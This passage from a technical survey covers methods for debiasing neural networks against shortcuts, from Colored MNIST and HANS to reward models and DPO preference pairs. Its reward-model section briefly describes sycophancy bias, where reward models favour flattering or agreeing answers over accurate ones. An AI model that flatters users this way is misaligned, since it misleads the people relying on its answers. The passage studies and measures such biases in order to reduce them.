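2. The usual gradient for the task follows. If the share of pairs with inconsistent predictions has reached a threshold, the method rescales the task gradient to a set fraction of the corrective one's length. Otherwise, the task gradient may be up to twice as long as the corrective one.

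GA estimates the balance from training errors, which disappear when the network memorises the samples. The pairs directly test whether changing the colour changes the answer, and a network can fail that test even if it classifies every training image correctly. Training with the pairs can also work when every training sample is aligned, and Surner and colleagues test it on such a version of Waterbirds. But someone has to know the bias and create the pairs. The convergence analysis for this method also assumes that the corrective loss is convex, which is not generally true of deep networks.

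Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues (2024) use simpler balancing in *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection*. They flag conflicting samples as outliers among the features of a biased network. They then fine-tune a conventionally trained network on batches with roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged images, adding three altered copies of each flagged image. They conclude that accurate detection makes complex debiasing methods unnecessary.

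The best-epoch results for GA partly support Pastore and colleagues, since fixed weights came within 2.4 points of GA on average. A short fine-tuning stage might end before the effect of balancing fades, and the altered copies should slow memorisation. However, they start from a network that has already learned the shortcut, which was the worst starting point for GA in the Colored MNIST test.

Fixed balancing remains common in 2026. De Moura Matos and colleagues keep their weights constant, and *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) fills half of each batch with minority samples and half with majority samples. This second method updates only the classifier head, on transformed features, so the network has less opportunity to memorise individual images than if every layer were trained.

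GA also assumes that every sample is either aligned or conflicting. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that many samples in real datasets are neither, because they contain no feature that strongly predicts the label. In COCO, a large photo collection, skateboards are correlated with men, but by the paper's measure only 8% of the images have a strongly predictive feature, compared with 100% in the usual benchmarks. GA would give these neutral samples the same weight as the aligned ones, so it could reduce the influence of most of a dataset to counter a shortcut that affects a small part of it.

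Wrong labels also cause problems for any method that bases its weights on errors. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) set the weights once, before training. They use a small validation set with group labels to build a reference distribution that favours minority groups, then calculate how well each training sample fits it. A mislabelled sample should fit badly and so get a low weight.

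In GA, such a sample can have the opposite effect. Suppose one of the five flagged images in the worked batch is mislabelled. The network gives the wrong label a probability of 0.01 and has memorised the other four images. The mislabelled image then supplies 96% of the flagged total and raises $r$ from 0.004 to 0.08. The aligned images get about 20 times as much weight as they would without the error, and nearly all of the gradient that should oppose the shortcut instead pushes the network to learn the wrong label.

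## Debiasing language models and reward models

Text classifiers also learn shortcuts, which researchers have studied most closely in *natural language inference*, the task of MultiNLI. Each example has two sentences, a *premise* followed by a *hypothesis*. Besides negation words, classifiers can use word overlap as a shortcut in MultiNLI, because a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise usually follows from it (*entailment*).

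*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that full word overlap between premise and hypothesis correctly indicates entailment in 2,158 MultiNLI training examples and fails to in 261, a bias ratio of about 89%. But in 133 of the counterexamples, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model can fit them with a second shortcut and keep the first. That leaves only 128 counterexamples in a training set of about 392,000 examples.

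To expose the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues generated a test set called HANS from templates. It has 30,000 sentence pairs, all with full overlap, and the first sentence entails the second in exactly half of them. For example, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", but "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". A model that relies only on overlap gets 50% of the pairs right.

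Four models trained on MultiNLI did almost perfectly on the entailed half of HANS but mostly scored below 10% on the non-entailed half. BERT was the best on several templates, yet it got 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object. All four models improved when their training data included examples like those in HANS, which suggests that they failed more because they hadn't seen enough counterexamples than because they lacked capacity.

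### Product of experts

Product of experts, which Zhao and colleagues tried on images, became a debiasing method through work on language. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a biased model on features that somebody has chosen because they carry a known shortcut. For HANS, this is a linear classifier with five measures of word overlap. They then freeze it and train the main model in combination with it. If $b_k$ is the biased model's probability for label $k$ and $p_k$ is the main model's, the combined probability is

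$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}.$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy of $\hat{p}$ but updates only the main model, which makes predictions alone at test time. The gradient with respect to the main model's logit for the correct label has size $1 - \hat{p}_y$, so it depends on how well the two models together predict that label.

Suppose there are two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and the biased model gives entailment a probability of 0.95 whenever the words overlap. The table compares the gradients for an aligned pair, where entailment is correct, and a conflicting pair, where it isn't. Reweighting here means Clark and colleagues' baseline, which multiplies each sample's loss by $1 - b_y$.

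| Main model's probability for the correct label | Method | Aligned pair | Conflicting pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Standard training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Reweighting | 0.025 | 0.475 | 19 |
| 0.5 | Product of experts | 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.9 | Standard training | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | Reweighting | 0.005 | 0.095 | 19 |
| 0.9 | Product of experts | 0.006 | 0.68 | 117 |

The aligned pair yields little gradient under the product because the biased model already predicts its label correctly. At first, reweighting favours the conflicting pair by the same factor as the product does. The two methods differ once the main model has learned something, because under the product the main model has to overcome the biased model's mistake. For the combined prediction to give the conflicting pair's correct label a probability of 90%, the main model has to give that label 99.4%.

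In this example, the biased model shifts every margin by a constant of about 2.9, so the effect of the product should fade over very long training, as the effect of a fixed sample weight does.

Reweighting also ignores how the biased model divides its probability among the wrong labels. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding a token to each MultiNLI hypothesis that matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so it almost ruled out one of the three labels. The biased model then gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example, which made the weights nearly uniform. On test data without the token, standard training scored 68.1%, reweighting 70.4% and the product 77.3%. A model trained without the token scored 78.9%.

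One weakness of the product is its assumption that, for a given label, the shortcut is independent of everything else in the input. In another synthetic test, a second token showed when the shortcut was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel the biased model's contribution in those cases, and the label indicated by the shortcut got an average probability of 22.5%, below the 33% expected by chance. Letting the main model learn how much weight to give the biased model on each example raised accuracy in this test from 71.9% to 75.8%. But on HANS, BERT did worse with this change (64.0%) than with the plain product (67.9%), and simple reweighting beat both (69.2%).

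### Biased models for unknown shortcuts

Two methods from 2020 obtain the biased model without anyone having to identify the shortcut first. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) train a copy of BERT on 2,000 random MultiNLI examples for three epochs. The small sample keeps the copy from learning much beyond surface patterns, and training on it repeatedly makes the copy confident. They chose these settings so that the copy would get 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples right and make more than 90% of its predictions with a confidence above 0.9.

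*Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh et al., 2020) limits the size of the biased model instead. That model, TinyBERT, has 4 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million and trains on the full dataset. It scored 66.9% on MultiNLI, but only 0.4% on the half of HANS where word overlap suggests the wrong label.

The next table compares standard training with product of experts for each source of the biased model. The last row averages the results Sanh and colleagues report for the two halves of HANS.

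| Source of the biased model | MultiNLI: standard | MultiNLI: product | HANS: standard | HANS: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap features | 84.2% | 83.0% | 62.4% | 67.9% |
| BERT trained on 2,000 examples | 84.5% | 80.7% | 61.5% | 68.5% |
| TinyBERT | 84.5% | 81.4% | 62.4% | 68.8% |

The two general methods do as well on HANS as the one designed for overlap, but they lose three to four points on MultiNLI instead of about one. Utama and colleagues suggest that their biased model picks up several shortcuts at once, which leaves the main model with less data to learn from. Reweighting with the same biased model gave 68.6% on HANS, so weighting samples instead of combining predictions made little difference. Results on HANS also vary a lot between runs, so gaps of one or two points between methods mean little. In the experiments with TinyBERT, the standard deviation on each half was six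 to eight points under the product.

Debiasing raised average accuracy on HANS but lowered it on half of the dataset. With TinyBERT as the biased model, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on the pairs where word overlap misleads, which is only slightly better than guessing, and fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the others. Some of the average improvement may therefore come from the model answering "entailment" less often rather than from better reading.

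A stronger biased model can make the main model much worse. When Sanh and colleagues used a biased model with 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the misleading half of HANS, 3% on the other half and 28% on MultiNLI, where guessing gives 33%. It had apparently learned to reverse the overlap rule, the failure that Luo, Huang and colleagues warned of with LfF. The larger biased model gets more of the training data right, so the main model learns mainly from the biased model's mistakes.

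These biased models seem to work reasonably well as detectors. Sanh and colleagues examined 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 43%, it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation, and in another 43%, entailment for a pair with at least five words in common. Known shortcuts account for 86% of the errors, although five shared words is a loose criterion. Utama and colleagues trained ten biased models on different samples. These usually scored 79% to 85% on examples that an overlap rule gets right and 56% to 59% on the rest. One run never did better than random guessing, but that failure is easy to notice.

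The approach also worked on PAWS, which tests whether a model can tell if two questions that share most of their words mean the same thing. For pairs with different meanings, reweighting raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 17.6 to 69.9. A model debiased specifically against word overlap reached 51.2. For pairs with the same meaning, reweighting lowered the score from 48.7 to 43.7.

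In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) derive the biased model from the main model's shallow representations instead of using a separate network, and they train both models at the same time.

Some recent work on sample weighting for text classifiers still uses BERT. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a conventionally trained model and weights held-out samples as automatic feature reweighting does, but without the correction for class size. Its new step is to adjust the logits only along the few directions in feature space where the heavily weighted samples vary most.

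When tuned without group labels, the method had the best worst-group accuracy, or came within 0.9 points of it, on all seven datasets, including MultiNLI and CivilComments. But results from a model with 110 million parameters are weak evidence about today's much larger language models. Reward models provide a more current test.

### Shortcuts in reward models

A *reward model* scores the responses of a language model, and developers use the scores to train the language model to give better responses. The reward model itself learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred. Let $r(x, y)$ be its score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $y^+$ and $y^-$ be the preferred and the rejected response. The usual training loss is

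$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

This loss is cross-entropy with two classes, and the difference between the scores is the margin, so the terms "aligned" and "conflicting" also apply to pairs. If the shortcut is length, a pair is aligned when people preferred the longer response and conflicting when they preferred the shorter one.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements showing that people prefer the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs in open datasets. Reward models turn this mild imbalance into a correlation between length and reward. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.27 for two reward models with 8 billion parameters, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

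Formatting, such as headings and lists, and agreement with the user can also act as shortcuts. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes the resulting *sycophancy bias* as a preference for responses that agree with or flatter the user over accurate and helpful ones. It tests for this bias with responses that are flattering but wrong.

With a bias ratio near 60%, there are plenty of conflicting pairs to learn from, unlike in Colored MNIST. But a high early loss is probably a poor way to find them. Under the condition that Fazla and Hashemi derived for the linear case, early loss would separate conflicting pairs from the rest at this ratio only if the shortcut were five times as strong as the intended feature.

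Length is also only partly a shortcut, because some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Bu and others in which balancing the training data by length weakened the link between length and reward but lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where people wanted the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled. The paper also argues that length is linked to sycophancy and expressed confidence, so a reward model that loses one of these cues may rely more on the others.

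### Reweighting preference pairs

Wang and colleagues reweighted 74,508 preference pairs to make a reward model less dependent on style. They started from the language model Gemma 2 9B and used the RM-Bench benchmark to define the bias. RM-Bench contains a short version of each response, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, which correspond to aligned samples, and the incorrect response does in Hard comparisons, which correspond to conflicting samples. In Normal comparisons, both responses have the same style.

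The method, called *patterning*, has three steps:

1. Train a reward model on the original data.
2. Estimate how giving each training pair more weight would change the loss on each part of the benchmark.
3. Calculate weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and train a new model with them.

For the second step, Wang and colleagues sample many slightly altered versions of the trained network. If the versions with a low loss on a certain training pair also tend to have a low loss on the Hard comparisons, more weight on that pair should reduce the Hard loss. Formally, the effect of pair $j$ on benchmark part $i$ is

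$$\chi_{ij} = -\text{Cov}\big[\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big],$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on that part, $\ell_j$ the loss on the pair and $L$ the average training loss. The weights are then

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j.$$

Here $d\mu$ lists the desired changes in the benchmark losses, $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse that turns these changes into the smallest suitable adjustment of the data, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of that adjustment. The main experiment used $d\mu = (2, -1, -2)$ for Easy, Normal and Hard. About 5% of the weights were negative. For those pairs, the training code swaps the two responses, so the model learns to prefer the response people rejected.

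The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs. The finer target has a separate goal for each of five kinds of prompt, such as chat and code. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, main target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, finer target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

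The first row shows that a model with 9 billion parameters can still depend heavily on a shortcut after fine-tuning. When style favored the wrong response, it did worse than guessing. Reweighting reduced the gap between Easy and Hard from 45 to 17 points. The loss on Easy almost exactly offset the gain on Hard, and accuracy on Normal fell slightly, so the new model relied less on style but was no better at judging content.

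The effect also varied by type of prompt. On chat prompts, accuracy on Hard rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, but on code prompts it stayed at 29%. On sensitive prompts that a model should answer, accuracy on Easy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. In these comparisons, the correct response is a full answer and the incorrect one is often a short refusal, so weakening the preference for length lowers accuracy. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this with an ablation.

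Weights based on length alone did far worse. They made accuracy higher on Hard than on Easy and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by more. The weights from patterning correlate only weakly with the difference in length (−0.23), so they evidently reflect other information about the pairs. Without recalculation, they also reduced the bias in the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and partly in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that they capture something about the data and not just about one network.

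The main reservation is that RM-Bench is used both to set the weights and to measure the result. RewardBench 2 is more independent, but Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing their settings. The method also needs a benchmark that already separates style from correctness, so the bias has to be known beforehand. Such a gain is also possible without sample weights. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside an already trained reward model, improved accuracy on Hard by up to 13.2 points, although on a different model.

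### Choosing pairs that isolate the shortcut

Another approach adds preference pairs in which only the shortcut varies. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) call two responses of equal quality a *tie* and mark either one as the winner with equal probability. They train language models with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by a constant, as an implicit reward.

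If the two responses in a tie differ only in their number of emojis, any difference $m$ between their implicit rewards has to come from the emojis. The loss on the tie, averaged over both choices of winner, has the derivative

$$\frac{d\ell}{dm} = \frac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right).$$

The model learns nothing from a tie if it is already indifferent between the responses. With $m = 2$ the derivative is 0.38, and with $m = 0.2$ it is 0.05. Moya and colleagues therefore pick the ties with the largest $|m|$, which requires running the model on each response but not computing gradients. Under a simplified model of the data, they prove that, among rules that use only $m$, this one gives the largest expected reduction in reliance on the shortcut, to first order.

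The rule was tested on two tasks with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. In the first, the model recommends one of two hotels, and details irrelevant to the hotels' quality correlate with the right choice in the training data. In the second, it chooses between a safe and an unsafe response, and the safe one usually has more emojis in the training data. The test data reverses both correlations.

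| 500 added ties | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Largest reward difference | 92.1% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. On the emoji task, 500 selected ties were needed to beat 750 random ones. A rule that needs more computation, because it estimates each tie's influence from gradients and the curvature of the loss, did about as well on the hotel task and worse on the emoji task.

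Like the use of loss to find minority samples, this method looks for examples on which the shortcut visibly affects the model. A large $|m|$ is a cleaner signal than a high loss, because the construction of the pair rules out difficulty and wrong labels as explanations. But the method requires knowing the shortcut and being able to change it without changing anything else. Deleting emojis is easy, but shortening an answer without making it less useful is much harder, and Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties for natural preference data. The evidence for this kind of selection is still thin, since it comes only from controlled tasks and one small language model.

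## What the methods must be told about the bias

Papers on finding minority samples often describe their setting as "unknown bias" because the training data has no labels for the bias attribute. Researchers can still use knowledge of the bias when they choose a method's settings or the epoch to report. Every method also has to assume something about how a shortcut differs from the task, because the two can't be told apart from the training data alone.

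### One dataset, two explanations

Suppose a version of Colored MNIST has only zeros and fours. Most images with label A are red zeros, most with label B are green fours, and 2% of the images break the pattern, such as a green zero with label A. The same training set could arise in two ways. The label may record the digit, with colour as a shortcut, in which case the green zero is one of the most useful images in the dataset. Or the label may record the colour, and annotators distracted by the shape got 2% of the images wrong, in which case the green zero is an error that training should ignore.

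One could prefer the digit here because it fits every label. The choice is rarely this clear in real data, because a noisy intended feature can fit the labels worse than the shortcut does. Which feature is intended depends on what people want the model to do on other data.

One common assumption is that the simpler feature is the shortcut. Li and colleagues object that this fails on Colored MNIST as soon as the task changes from naming digits to naming colours. Their own method, Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), which finds minority samples by their distance from the class centres, assumes instead that the shortcut is *stronger* than the intended feature. In their model of the data, a sample with label $y = \pm 1$ has the features $(Ba,\, y)$ plus noise. Here $a = \pm 1$ is the bias attribute, which equals $y$ with probability $\rho$, and $B$ is the strength of the shortcut. The centre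 of class $y$ is then at $((2\rho - 1)By,\; y)$, and a conflicting sample lies closer to the wrong centre if

$$(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1.$$

The shortcut has to be only 2% stronger than the intended feature at a bias ratio of 98%, but about 2.2 times as strong at 60%.

This assumption works better when the task changes. If the task is to name the colour, a green zero lies among the other green images, so NSF finds no minority to correct for. Li and colleagues made a similar swap on CelebA, predicting gender with hair colour as the bias attribute, and worst-group accuracy rose slightly, from 90.6% to 92.4%. But NSF can miss a weak shortcut that still does damage, and they acknowledge that weaker biases may limit it.

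The other approaches rest on different assumptions:

| Approach | Assumption | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| High early loss (LfF, JTT, ECS) | The network learns the shortcut before the task | Many samples are mislabelled or simply hard |
| Distance from class centres (NSF) | The shortcut is stronger than the intended feature | The shortcut is weak |
| Sensitivity to blurring after training | Memorised samples change class more easily | The blur hides the object or the shortcut |
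| Penalty on large logits | The dominant feature is the one to restrain | The dominant feature is the intended one |
| Several disagreeing predictors | One of them learns the intended rule | The unlabelled data has the same correlation |
| Group DRO, retraining on balanced groups | Somebody has named the right attribute | The model relies on another attribute |

### Labels for choosing the settings

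JTT needs no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose its settings. To see how much these labels mattered, they tuned three methods once for average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, and once for worst-group accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
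|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without the labels, all three methods did worse than standard training, which reached 72.6% and 47.2%. The comparison is slightly unfair because standard training had also been tuned for the worst group. Even so, the debiasing methods' ability to find minority samples didn't help without a way to tell which settings used it well.

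A model usually loses some average accuracy when it stops using the shortcut, so choosing settings for the highest average accuracy rules out those that reduce the bias. Liu and colleagues found that this approach typically led to weaker L2 penalties and more training epochs, the conditions under which fixed sample weights lose their effect.

The number of labels can be small. JTT reached 86.9% accuracy on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set (119 images), but accuracy fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, accuracy didn't fall even with a twentieth of the validation set, which is 993 images.

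The full Waterbirds validation set has about 1,190 images, with each kind of bird split evenly between land and water. If waterbirds are as common there as in the training set, about 135 of these images show a waterbird on land, compared with 56 in the whole training set. Anyone who has labelled that many images could also train on them. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) does this by retraining the last layer on group-balanced data. In the results that Li and colleagues collect, it beats JTT on all four standard datasets, by 0.8 to 7.2 points.

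Liu and colleagues say that practitioners must know about the spurious correlation to define the groups, and that this may be difficult in real applications. JTT therefore reduces the labelling effort more than it reduces the need to know the bias.

### Choosing the best epoch

The best-epoch scores that Zhao and colleagues consider too optimistic come from picking the epoch with the highest accuracy on the unbiased test set.

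Part of the optimism is statistical. If accuracy fluctuates around a constant level with a standard deviation of one point, the highest of 200 independent measurements will be about 2.7 points above that level. Accuracies in neighbouring epochs are correlated, so the real effect is smaller.

A larger problem is that somebody who doesn't know the bias can't tell when to stop training, because the peak is visible only on unbiased data. Suppose accuracy on conflicting samples falls from 80% to 40% during training. On validation data with a bias ratio of 99%, the average falls by only 0.4 points, and a gain of half a point on aligned samples would hide the decline.

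Best-epoch scores favour unstable methods the most, because those methods' scores drop the most between the best epoch and the final one. Of the ten methods that Zhao and colleagues tested without bias labels on Biased CelebA, LfF ranks third by best-epoch score and last by final-epoch score.

### Doing without validation labels

Li and colleagues compare methods on worst-group accuracy and list five as using no group labels, even for validation: JTT, NSF, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), MaskTune and CnC. MaskTune hides the parts of an image that the first model relied on. CnC trains a network to represent samples of the same class similarly, even if a biased model treats them differently. For comparison, they also include Group DRO and DFR, which use group labels.

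| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| MaskTune | 86.4% | 78.0% | | |
| CnC | 88.5% | 88.8% | | 68.9% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| NSF | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% |
| *Group DRO* | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| *DFR* | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The table's entry for JTT is misleading because its figures are identical to those Liu and colleagues obtained by tuning with group labels. Tuned without group labels, JTT would score 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, so NSF's lead over a label-free JTT is much larger than the table suggests.

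Part of NSF's result on Waterbirds may also come from balanced validation data. Li and colleagues learn NSF's feature transformation from validation images. They don't use the group labels of these images, but someone who knew the bias had already balanced the backgrounds. Hill and colleagues showed how much retraining gains from better-balanced held-out data. A fairer test would take the held-out images from the biased training set, as AFR does.

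NSF and group DRO both average 82.0% over the four datasets. This tie depends entirely on CivilComments, where NSF is almost ten points ahead of every other method, including the two that use group labels. Without that dataset, NSF averages 82.8% and group DRO 86.0%. The unusual lead on CivilComments needs replication before anyone concludes that group labels are no longer useful.

Li and colleagues also tested NSF on CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays for which they specify no particular shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 31.2% for standard training, 60.4% for JTT, 70.2% for NSF and 74.5% for group DRO, which uses group labels. NSF therefore achieved most of group DRO's improvement over standard training.

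### When every training sample is aligned

Searching for minority samples is pointless if the training set contains none, because a rule based on the digit and a rule based on colour then fit every image equally well.

One response is to learn both rules and decide between them later. Li and colleagues cite *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2023) as an example. This method gives a network several output heads and trains all of them to predict the training labels. It also uses unlabelled images in which the features come apart, such as green zeros. On these images, it penalises the statistical dependence between the heads' predictions. For two heads, a simplified objective is

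$$\ell(f_1) + \ell(f_2) + \lambda\, I(f_1; f_2),$$

where the losses come from the labelled data and the *mutual information* $I$, computed on the unlabelled data, measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. If both heads used colour, each prediction would reveal the other, and the penalty would be high. It is also high if one head always gives the opposite answer, which is why the method doesn't simply reward disagreement. A head that uses colour and another that uses the digit have a low penalty if the two features vary independently in the unlabelled images.

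Someone then has to choose a head, and in the simplest case one correctly labeled green zero is enough, because the heads classify it differently. The method therefore leaves the human decision until the end and requires little labeling for it, but it still needs images that break the correlation, though these can be unlabeled. There is also no guarantee that any head will learn the intended rule, since a head that relies on a third cue could satisfy the penalty just as well.

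Another approach creates the missing samples. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) describe Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which works as follows:

1. A generative model alters each training image just enough to change the biased network's prediction.
2. A teacher, who may be a human expert, decides whether the altered image really belongs to the new class.
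3. If it doesn't, the alteration has exposed a mistake. The image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The network trains further on the enlarged set.

For example, the generator might turn a red zero green, so that the network classifies it as a four. The teacher still labels it a zero, which adds a bias-conflicting sample to the training set. According to Delzer and Bender, earlier experiments with CFKD reduced bias even when the original data had no conflicting samples. Nobody has to name the shortcut in advance, but the teacher has to know the task well enough to classify unusual images.

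### More than one shortcut

Most methods divide the training data into two kinds of sample. That works poorly when the data contains two shortcuts, as in Multi-Color MNIST, where the left colour matches the digit in 99% of images and the right colour in 95%. If the colours vary independently, then out of 60,000 images, about 2,970 have a mismatch only in the right colour, 570 only in the left, and 30 in both.

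Suppose a detector finds exactly the 600 images in which the left colour doesn't match the digit, and reweighting gives them half of the total weight. The left colour now matches in only 50% of the weighted data, while the right colour still matches in 95%, so the right colour has become the better shortcut. This would explain why LfF came to rely on it.

Finding every conflicting image isn't enough to remove both correlations. Most of the 3,570 images with any conflict still have a matching left colour. If this set gets half of the total weight, the left colour matches in 92% of the weighted data and the right colour in 58%. To remove both correlations, the method would have to distinguish all four combinations of matching and conflicting colours, and one of those has only 30 images.

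Zhao and colleagues compare ECS+GA with LfF and three other methods, PGI, EIIL and DebiAN, whose figures they take from the DebiAN paper. EIIL infers groups from the errors of a standard network and trains a model whose predictions should hold across those groups. The third column of the table averages the results for four test groups (neither colour conflicts with the digit, only the left does, only the right does, or both do). The last column estimates accuracy on images whose two colours are drawn at random from ten, so both conflict with the digit 81% of the time.

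| Method | Both colours conflict | Average of four groups | Estimate for random colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 5.1% | 52.0% | 14% |
| PGI | 9.5% | 54.3% | 19% |
| EIIL | 10.9% | 69.7% | 25% |
| DebiAN | 16.0% | 72.0% | 29% |
| ECS+GA | 24.3% | 77.5% | 37% |

ECS+GA is the best of the five, but its average of 77.5% makes the problem look closer to solved than it is, because the images it does worst on, those in which neither colour helps, count for only a quarter of the average. By the same calculation, standard training would score about 16% on random colours, so LfF does not improve on it.

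### When the labelled attribute is not the shortcut

Researchers know which shortcut Colored MNIST contains because they put it there. For natural photographs, they choose one labelled attribute, such as gender, and assume that the network relies on it.

Delzer and Bender ran into trouble with this assumption when they tried to recover group labels with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy first computes a heatmap for each image by tracing the network's output back through the layers. Each pixel $i$ receives a relevance $R_i$, and the relevances add up to the output:

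$$f(x) = \sum_i R_i.$$

SpRAy then groups images with similar heatmaps, and a person inspects the groups to see which cue each one reflects. For CelebA, the groups often followed background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour happened to correlate with hair colour in their sample of 1,000 photographs. For Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue, the intended shortcut was the colour cast of images from different hospitals. SpRAy instead picked out a black bar that covered part of a few images and happened to occur in only one class.

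SpRAy failed to produce usable labels for four of Delzer and Bender's nine datasets. On the others, automatic clustering was rarely enough, so they drew the groups by hand after looking at many plots. They doubt that someone without prior knowledge of the shortcut could have reproduced the results. The labels were nearly perfect only when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background.

These failures also make detection scores harder to interpret. ECS found half of the photographs in Biased CelebA that conflict with the gender bias. If the network partly relied on makeup or the background, some of those photographs would be easy for it, and some that count as aligned would be difficult. Part of ECS's apparent error could then come from a mismatch between the label file and the cue the network uses. The published figures don't show how large that part is.

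Better worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that the model now uses the intended feature. In Li and colleagues' CelebA experiment, the task is to recognise hair colour, and gender is the bias attribute. Their heatmaps show the standard network focusing on the hair and the debiased one on the face. They list hair colour as the known bias and present this shift as a success, but the attention seems to have moved in the wrong direction. Heatmaps of a few photographs are weak evidence, and the group accuracies did improve, but it isn't clear what the debiased network learned.

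### Which rankings hold up

Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a network that has already learned a shortcut. Besides DFR, group DRO and CFKD, they tested P-ClArC, which removes the direction in feature space linked to the shortcut, and RR-ClArC, which penalises the network for being sensitive to that direction. In the main experiment, they gave every method except CFKD the true group labels.

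They made the task deliberately hard. Eight of the nine datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight training images in each minority group. In the "symmetric" versions, 98% of each class was aligned, while in the "asymmetric" versions, only one class had a rare group. The ninth dataset, Follicles, has 1,507 microscope images in which the size of an ovarian follicle correlates naturally with its maturity. The table gives unbiased accuracy on four datasets and the mean over all nine. In Squares, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the background. In the smile dataset, the shortcut is the opacity of a watermark.

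| Method | Squares, symmetric | Smiles, symmetric | Camelyon17, asymmetric | Follicles | Mean of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1% | 51.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% | 64.7% |
| DFR | 52.1% | 57.5% | 81.8% | 82.7% | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | 61.3% | 56.3% | 81.0% | 79.2% | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | 78.6% | 65.9% | 81.5% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.6% | 68.7% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 78.9% |
| CFKD | 94.5% | 79.6% | 75.4% | 83.9% | 84.1% |

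CFKD had the highest accuracy on six datasets, but this isn't a neutral result. Bender also led the work that introduced CFKD. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, CFKD gained nothing, and DFR did best despite having the lowest mean of the five methods.

DFR was also at a disadvantage. It normally retrains the last layer on unseen images, but here it had to reuse training images, and it had only 32 of them on the eight small datasets. The networks had usually memorised these images, which left almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, with 93 images per group, DFR came within 1.2 points of CFKD.

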